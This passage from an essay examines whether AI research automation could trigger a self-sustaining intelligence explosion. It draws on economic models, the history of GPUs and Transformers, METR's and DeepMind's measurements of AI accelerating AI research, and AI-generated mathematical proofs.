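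Ideas for improving chips have become harder to find, but not fast enough to rule out a self-sustaining loop. Thorstad cites Bloom and colleagues' measurements of the rising research effort behind Moore's law as evidence that ideas get harder to find. In 1998 Hanson similarly doubted that doubling the number of hardware researchers would halve the time computers took to double in speed. But chip density doubled about every two years while research effort doubled about every ten, so one doubling of research went with four or five doublings of density. If researchers were programs running on the chips, each doubling in their number would lead to enough computing power for four or five more doublings, and k would be far above 1.

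However, the calculation leaves out factories and machines. Printing with extreme ultraviolet light took decades to develop, and much of that time went on building and testing equipment. Bottlenecks therefore seem the more serious of Thorstad's two main objections.

### Research that speeds up itself

The most plausible loop today is AI doing the research that improves AI. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider future systems that could do all of this work, from choosing the questions to training the next system. More efficient software would let the same chips run more of these AI researchers, who would then make the software more efficient still. This software loop can run without new factories, unlike the two other loops described in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI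 Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), in which AI improves chip technology or helps to produce more chips.

Whether it would accelerate depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose that each doubling of all the research done so far produces r doublings in the efficiency of the software, and that more efficient software lets proportionally more researchers run. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose also that the first takes a year. If r is 2, each doubling takes 71 per cent as long as the last, so all the later ones, however many, fit into the following two and a half years. If r is 0.5, progress continues but keeps slowing down, because each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and the first four take 15 years.

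Eth and Davidson conclude from the past rate of improvement in AI algorithms that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. They also examine two bottlenecks: training a new system from scratch takes months, and testing new ideas often requires expensive computing. They think there may be ways around both. For example, more efficient algorithms have already made training runs and experiments cheaper, so the loop might gradually ease both bottlenecks.

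Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, is more sceptical in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an article from the same month. It estimates that a singularity through software alone would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. But AI researchers also need experiments. The computing power used for experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both grown three- or fourfold a year in recent years, which suggests that experiments matter but doesn't show how much.

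The answer depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of one input by using more of another. Suppose that thought and experiments are equally important at the start, and that the supply of thought becomes unlimited while the number of experiments stays fixed. The standard formula in economics gives these limits:

| Elasticity of substitution | Greatest possible speed-up of research |
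|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Epoch AI uses 0.7 as an example because economists have estimated that figure for labour and machinery in American manufacturing. It concludes that, at this value, a software loop would fizzle out before efficiency had risen tenfold, but acknowledges that nobody has a good estimate for AI research. In the table, raising the value from 0.7 to 0.9 turns a surge into something very like a singularity. Measurements of how much AI already speeds up AI research should eventually narrow the range.

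### Research or the whole economy?

Epoch AI also argues that research contributes less to economic growth than most people think. Output per hour of work in the United States has grown by about 1.9 per cent a year since 1988, and Epoch AI attributes about 0.4 percentage points of that, or roughly 20 per cent of the growth, to public and private research. About half came from investment in more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest from better management, experience and the spread of existing knowledge. American employers spend about twenty times as much on all labour as on research labour. Epoch AI therefore expects AI to contribute most by doing ordinary work throughout the economy.

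The 20 per cent figure probably understates research's contribution, because much of the investment would not have been worthwhile without new technology to invest in. In the standard model of growth, the long-run effect of a rise in productivity is the direct effect divided by labour's share of income, about 0.6. That would raise the contribution of research from 0.4 points to about 0.67, or 35 per cent of the total. But we can't predict from a historical share what would happen if the amount of research grew a thousandfold while everything else grew slowly.

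Epoch AI's other argument is that research will not be automated long before everything else, because by the time AI can do all of a researcher's tasks, it will already be able to do most other jobs. Epoch AI listed 14 tasks from an official survey of medical scientists' work and judged that only six of them, including just one of the five most important, needed nothing beyond abstract reasoning. The other four most important tasks included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. The argument is persuasive for medicine but less so for AI research, most of which people do on computers.

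Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the article, are also founders of Mechanize, so they have a commercial interest in broad automation. They think that automating labour throughout the economy could eventually make it grow at least ten times faster than today. Their argument is compatible with choosing AI as a key technology, but they disagree with Forethought about where AI will have its greatest effect. If they're right, a sudden take-off by one secretive laboratory is much less likely.

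### Can general intelligence supply the missing inputs?

Most of these disputes stem from a disagreement about whether general intelligence is a single technology that can supply the inputs a narrow programme would otherwise lack. If it can, a plan with one target might still draw on every field. Engelbart's mouse could not contribute an idea from chemistry, but one copy of a general AI could work as a chemist and another as an optical engineer. Its copies might therefore serve as Sandberg's minimum group, the nation or world economy of specialists, in place of human experts.

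Such an AI would make some distant combinations easier to find. The knowledge Hollerith needed about looms, telegraphs and railway tickets already existed, and a program that had read about all three could have combined it. Such an AI might also predict some obstacles. The flaw in calcium fluoride that helped end work on 157-nanometre lenses surprised the chip industry in 2001, although it followed from long-established optics.

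Other inputs don't exist until somebody produces them. The scientists at Los Alamos knew that reactor-made plutonium might contain a troublesome isotope, but they could learn how much only by building a reactor and measuring its product. An AI would also need people or robots to make its chips and supply its electricity, so the loops through chip technology and chip production are slower than the software loop.

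A million copies of one program might also not work like a community of a million people, because copies with the same training are likely to overlook the same things. Many of the small insights Hanson describes come from people who use a tool for purposes its makers never considered, and an AI that tests its tools only on its own research would miss these. Developers could train copies differently and give them different work, but the result would be closer to Epoch AI's broad automation than to UberTool.

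Even if a general intelligence could supply its own missing inputs, it would have to exist first. Until then, the people trying to create it have to get hardware, data and ideas from wherever others have developed them. Yudkowsky partly recognised this problem in his 1999 plan, which called for a whole software industry to develop before anyone finished the seed AI.

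## Artificial intelligence as a test of concentrated effort

Both supporters and critics of targeting can cite the history of AI as evidence. *Language models*, neural networks that learn to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, are the closest thing anyone has built to a general intelligence. Their developers took their hardware, their data and some of their ideas from people working on something else, as critics of targeting would expect. A few companies then concentrated on this one kind of program, spent far more than the Manhattan Project cost, and produced models with abilities ranging from translation to proving theorems.

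### Games, translation and old web pages

A neural network is a long series of calculations with adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. Developers train it by gradient descent, which requires working out how much each parameter contributed to the error.

Most of this work consists of multiplying tables of numbers, and many of the multiplications can run at the same time. The calculations that colour the pixels in a video game can also run in parallel, and Nvidia and its rivals developed graphics processors for gamers that did more and more of them at once. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use the chips for other purposes, mainly scientific and engineering calculations. Five years later Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto used two gaming cards to train a network that won a contest in recognising objects in photographs.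 The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15 per cent of the test images, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up.

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses this history to explain why good ideas can look bad for decades. Hooker says an idea wins the lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Researchers knew how to train networks with several layers by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow to reveal what such networks could do. Hooker notes that in 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores for a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors. Someone ranking AI approaches by results in 1995 would have put neural networks low on the list, largely because of the hardware available at the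 time.

Some people foresaw that AI would need parallel hardware. In the 1980s the American company Thinking Machines built a computer for AI with up to 65,536 simple processors, but the company went bankrupt in 1994. They could not have foreseen that the hardware would come from video games. Gamers paid for two decades of chip development that the small market for AI research could not have supported. Google later designed its own chips for neural networks, but by then researchers using graphics processors had already shown that the networks were worth the money.

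Several people invented the training method. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, described its core in 1970 as a way to trace rounding errors through a calculation. In 1986 the psychologist David Rumelhart, with Hinton and Ronald Williams, showed what networks could learn with it. They did not need Linnainmaa's work, so the method's most surprising source was probably dispensable, as Babbage's work was in the history of the punched card.

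*Attention*, the idea at the centre of today's models, came from a much closer field, machine translation, which Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio were trying to improve in 2014. Neural translation programs at the time squeezed each sentence into a single list of numbers before translating it, and did badly on long sentences. With attention, the program gives every word of the original a weight for each word it translates. Suppose three words have relevance scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the next word of the translation. Raising e to the power of each score gives 7.4, 2.7 and 1, and dividing by their total gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program then relies mostly on the first word but also uses the other two.

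In 2017 a team at Google, also working mainly on translation, built a network called the *Transformer* that relies almost entirely on attention. Earlier networks read a sentence one word at a time, because each step depended on the one before. The Transformer processes all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics processors well. Both teams were doing ordinary targeted research, in which specialists try to make a known technology work better.

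Most of the people who wrote the text used to train language models had no interest in AI and were reviewing hotels, arguing about politics or explaining how to fix a tap. OpenAI collected web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had recommended to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. A year later, it took 60 per cent of GPT-3's training examples from Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive that began in 2007 to give researchers and small companies the kind of data that search engines had. No AI programme could have commissioned so much writing. The text contained much of the everyday knowledge that Japan's Fifth Generation engineers had been unable to write down as rules.

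The chips and the text came from outside AI research, while attention came from inside it. A large share of the components were therefore remote, although such a short list, drawn up with hindsight, can't establish a general rate. All of these components existed by 2017, so the companies that then concentrated on language models did not have to foresee them, and did not delay them by drawing money away from games or websites.

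### Making one kind of model larger

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, but a very similar design. OpenAI trained it only to predict text, but it could also translate, answer factual questions, do simple arithmetic and write short programs, often after seeing a few examples. One reason is that predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook takes some knowledge of chemistry. Improving a single measure therefore improved many abilities at once, so in Stanley and Lehman's terms the problem was much less deceptive than the one the Fifth Generation project had faced.

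Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined how much of the progress came from new ideas. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this reduction, they removed recent improvements from a small Transformer and measured how much more computing it then needed. They also trained Transformers of various sizes alongside LSTMs, the previous standard networks for text, which read one word at a time.

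Most individual improvements reduced the computing needed by a factor of less than two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM, gave a predicted total of 21.7, but the actual gain from using them together was 7.9. Improvements evidently overlap, so combining ten good components may produce a much smaller gain than their separate gains would predict.

The switch to the Transformer was different because its advantage grew with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues set an easy target for accuracy, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the Transformer. With a harder target it needed 29 times as much, and at the scale of large models in 2017 it would have needed about 77 times as much. They extended these trends to the much larger models of 2023:

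| Change | Reduction in computing at 2023 scale | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| A better balance between the size of the model and the amount of text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the other changes in the estimate | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, each innovation's share is calculated from the logarithm of its gain. Two innovations account for 88 per cent of the total. The second corrected scaling advice that had led developers to make their models too large for the amount of text they used.

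Critics of targeting can point to the first row of the table. A company that set out in 2013 to build the largest possible LSTM would have missed most of the available gain, and the better network, the Transformer, came from a team with a more modest goal. But the table also shows that concentration mattered, since the Transformer was a moderate improvement in small models and became an enormous one only because companies kept spending more on larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that steady growth in computing, more than a steady supply of ideas, may explain why algorithms appear to have improved smoothly.

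Small trials can also mislead about such innovations. The Fifth Generation's planners might have avoided their mistake by demanding a small working example before paying for a large programme. The same test would have identified the Transformer as the better network but greatly understated its value. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms might do worse than existing ones at a small scale and better at a large one, in which case only someone willing to spend heavily on an unpromising idea would find them.

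Their figures for 2023 are long extrapolations, because the largest network they trained had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth of GPT-3's. Their total is also lower than the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5, which better training data or many small innovations might explain. They measured only the computing needed for training, so their method captures little or none of the benefit from changes that make training more reliable, or from the later training that turns a predictor of text into a useful assistant. The many small insights that Hanson considers essential could be concentrated in those two areas.

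The study also gives a reason for caution about dating a singularity by extending a trend in algorithms, because a forecaster could correctly measure rapid progress in years when researchers had no new ideas. Computing for leading models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM rises with the 0.35th power of computing, it grows by a factor of 4.1^0.35, or about 1.64, every year, even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues calculate a similar rate, 63 per cent a year, for a series of modern models compared with LSTMs, but no growth when the same models are compared with ordinary Transformers.

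This growth in computing has made AI an unusually large concentrated effort. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). Even after adjusting for inflation, that is several times what the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, and other companies are also making very large investments in AI. The critics' fear that a concentrated effort will starve other research assumes that the effort is large compared with the rest of research, which is at least plausible for AI.

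Hooker's argument suggests that the damage might fall on alternative research ideas. As chips become more specialised, she writes, leaving "the beaten path of research ideas" becomes more expensive. A rival to the Transformer now has to compete on chips that engineers designed with the Transformer in mind. The success of language models is good evidence that much progress is possible on this path, but poor evidence that the path is better than others, because nobody has spent comparable sums on an alternative.

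### How much AI speeds up AI research

A key technology would be especially valuable if it helped to produce its own successors. In October 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that using AI had not significantly accelerated its AI research overall. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes the evidence, which included a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code. Agents did all the work on 11.9 per cent of proposed code changes in September, up from 7.5 per cent in April, but people still had to contribute to the rest. People also chose the research directions, designed the experiments and diagnosed problems in training.

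DeepMind's index of its models' abilities, which combines 92 tests, rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards. This 30 per cent increase in the rate was not statistically significant. About six months of data can't rule out a modest acceleration, so the finding is stronger evidence against a dramatic acceleration than against a small one. The company's newest model at the time, Gemini 4 Argon, was above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

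About six weeks later DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that using AI to build better AI was driving the recent leap in the company's models. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) points out that the interview gave no figure for the effect. The two statements may not conflict, since Google released further models in between, including Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Their contexts also differed, as the October figures came from a safety report, in which a small effect was reassuring, while the interview was about catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

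A large gain in one part of the work can produce only a small gain overall, as one of Google's own results shows. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to propose and test algorithms, sped up by 23 per cent one of the matrix calculations used to train Gemini. According to Playtech.ro's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, this reduced training time by only about 1 per cent, which implies that the calculation had taken up roughly a twentieth of the total.

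The most detailed measurements come from Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but considered this number very uncertain.

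If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the rate without AI would have been 1.2, so progress with AI would be about 1.7 times as fast as without it. Employees who used the company's best internal model thought it made them around 12 times as productive. The two figures are compatible if much of the work does not speed up. For example, if 55 per cent of the time goes on work AI cannot speed up and the rest goes 12 times faster, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.55 + 0.45/12), or about 1.7. METR regarded the employees' answers, which came from informal polls, as very weak evidence, so the 55 per cent is only an illustration.

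METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its mind several times during the investigation. It also acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the removal by saying that the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to know by how much.

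The result surprised people who had studied the subject. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

These figures are good evidence that concentrated work on AI now produces a tool that helps with the same work, as Engelbart hoped the mouse and hypertext would. They do not settle the theoretical dispute over self-improvement, because research could speed up by a factor of 1.7 even under its most pessimistic assumptions. A better test will be whether the pace of research keeps rising as AI takes over more of the work. The people at Anthropic told METR that AI still contributed mainly as an assistant.

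### Knowledge that nobody has put together

AI could do more for the critics' problem if it found the distant components that planners cannot foresee. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed that published research contained useful connections nobody had noticed. He had read about Raynaud's disease, in which the blood vessels of the fingers narrow painfully in the cold. Some articles reported that patients tended to have thick blood and platelets that clumped easily. Other articles reported that fish oil made blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump. Hardly anyone who worked on one subject read about the other, and nobody had published the obvious suggestion that fish oil might help. A small trial in 1989 found that it helped patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying cause, but not those whose Raynaud's resulted from another disease.

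Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge". In general, one literature connects A with B, another connects B with C, and no one has connected A with C. In 1988 he applied the method to migraine and found 11 indirect connections with a lack of magnesium. Later trials of magnesium had mixed results, but several found that it reduced the number of attacks.

Swanson and the neuroscientist Neil Smalheiser later wrote a program, Arrowsmith, to help with the search, but it produced too many candidates. If a substance affects 50 things in the body, and articles connect each of these with 200 diseases, there are 10,000 chains. Almost all of them are worthless, and the program could not filter them out. Someone who knew medicine had to read through the list, and then someone else had to run a trial.

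Language models can do much more of the reading and judging, and the clearest results so far are in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly the same distance apart. Erdős thought that no arrangement of a given number of points could do much better than a grid. Rambler's *ИИ опроверг знаменитую геометрическую гипотезу 80-летней давности* explains that the model used a method from algebraic number theory to construct huge lattices in many dimensions, then projected them onto the plane. The resulting arrangements have far more equal distances than Erdős thought possible.

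Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said that the necessary ideas were already in the literature but that combining them took ingenuity. Samuel Mansfield of the University of Manchester added that few experts in geometry know enough number theory to have tried, and that most had not seriously considered that Erdős might be wrong. This resembles Swanson's case, in which two groups of specialists each held half of the answer. The fields are closer than weaving and arithmetic, however, since Erdős himself had used number theory to analyse the grid. According to OpenAI, the model was general-purpose and had not been trained specifically for mathematical research. A developer who concentrates on general ability can therefore get a combination of distant ideas that nobody at the company had in mind.

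Henry Yuen, a computer scientist, was well placed to judge another result because it extended his own. It concerns games in which two players who share entangled particles, but cannot communicate, answer a referee's questions. Yuen proved in 2016 that the players' chance of winning many copies of such a game at once falls as the number of copies grows, but he could not prove that it falls exponentially. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved this and solved nine other open problems (Aaronson 2026, *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*). Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof starts where his stopped and gets further with techniques that specialists in two branches of analysis, operator theory and functional analysis, probably already knew. Only a month before, he had tried the problem on an earlier model, GPT-5.5, without much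 progress.

The larger results of the autumn are harder to trace. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP. The proofs concern two numbers calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. Efficient shortcuts exist for calculating the determinant of a large table, and the proofs show that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), several of that month's results share a framework from the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions.

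If that is right, the framework is a small key technology, because one set of tools made several problems tractable at once. It is fairly close to earlier work, since researchers had used tensors for decades to study the related question of how quickly computers can multiply matrices. The same series of OpenAI papers includes an exact answer to how fast that multiplication can be in principle.

The most interesting case would be the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in March 2026 that a proof would almost certainly need either a new kind of mathematics or a link between two previously unconnected areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, completed the proof with Claude in November. It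 is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and mathematicians can't yet say which of Tao's alternatives is correct.

IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Alpöge's timeline of the work mentions determinants and *theta lifts*, which carry information between different families of highly symmetrical functions. He admitted that he had a limited command of some of this mathematics. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford compares this proof with OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. He said the earlier proof used many things that people "had toyed with" but had not put together, whereas the new one seemed to have completely different ingredients. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thought it was too early to tell how much of the new proof was a conceptual breakthrough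 and how much used existing techniques.

Where mathematicians know the ingredients, then, most came from the problem's own field or a neighbouring one, and the achievement lay in combining them. That resembles what the patent and grant studies found about knowledge in general. These results also weaken the strong reading of the foresight premise in practice. Nobody had to tell the models which branch of mathematics to borrow from, because they could try many approaches and discard the ones that failed. Using models also reduces the problem of specialisation that Sandberg described, since one model can draw on several fields that few people master together.

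Persistence, speed and the ability to hold a very long argument together probably mattered as much to the success as breadth. The mathematician Gil Kalai had organised open online collaborations on two famous problems, one about paths along the edges of many-dimensional polyhedra (the polynomial Hirsch conjecture) and one about patterns of overlapping sets. Anyone could join, so the projects could draw on many kinds of expertise, but neither solved its problem. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model settled both, in papers that came out on the same day.

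Mathematics is also unusually well suited to this kind of search. Lean can check a finished proof exactly, as Arthur and Polak's program could check a circuit, so a wrong combination wastes only computing time, whereas testing the fish oil hypothesis required a clinical trial. The published results are biased towards successes, as Burke's chains are, because companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom say how many they attempted.

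A proof may also have little practical use. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts writes that the Hirsch result has limited practical relevance. It rules out a fast version of the simplex method, a standard way to solve planning and scheduling problems, but only in an idealised form that working software does not follow. Its one useful consequence is to show that a common trick, slightly altering a problem's limits, provides a real advantage. Huiberts and her colleagues had already proved that this trick guarantees a reasonable running time.

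### Choosing what to study

Scientists who use AI may explore less widely as a group, even if AI can connect distant fields. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study in *Nature*, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations and began leading research projects more than a year earlier. But AI-assisted research covered a range of topics that was almost 5 per cent narrower, and there was 22 per cent less engagement among the later papers that built on it.

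They attribute this to AI working best where data are plentiful, which draws scientists toward established questions and away from those with little data. Each scientist gains by moving, but science as a whole studies a narrower range of questions. This differs from the starvation critics usually describe, because fields can be neglected without anyone cutting their budgets.

A 5 per cent reduction is small compared with a threefold increase in output. Ambitious scientists may also be quicker to adopt AI, which would exaggerate its benefits to their careers. Most of the papers used AI for particular tasks, such as classifying images or predicting the properties of molecules. A model trained on text about every field might encourage wider exploration than a tool that needs a large set of measurements to work.

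For that to happen, the models would have to be good at choosing questions as well as answering them. Proving a theorem gives developers a clear signal of success to use in training. The value of a research proposal may not become clear for years, and then only if somebody carries it out, so developers have much less feedback to train on.

This may be one reason people still choose the research directions at DeepMind. METR found a similar limit at Anthropic. According to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.
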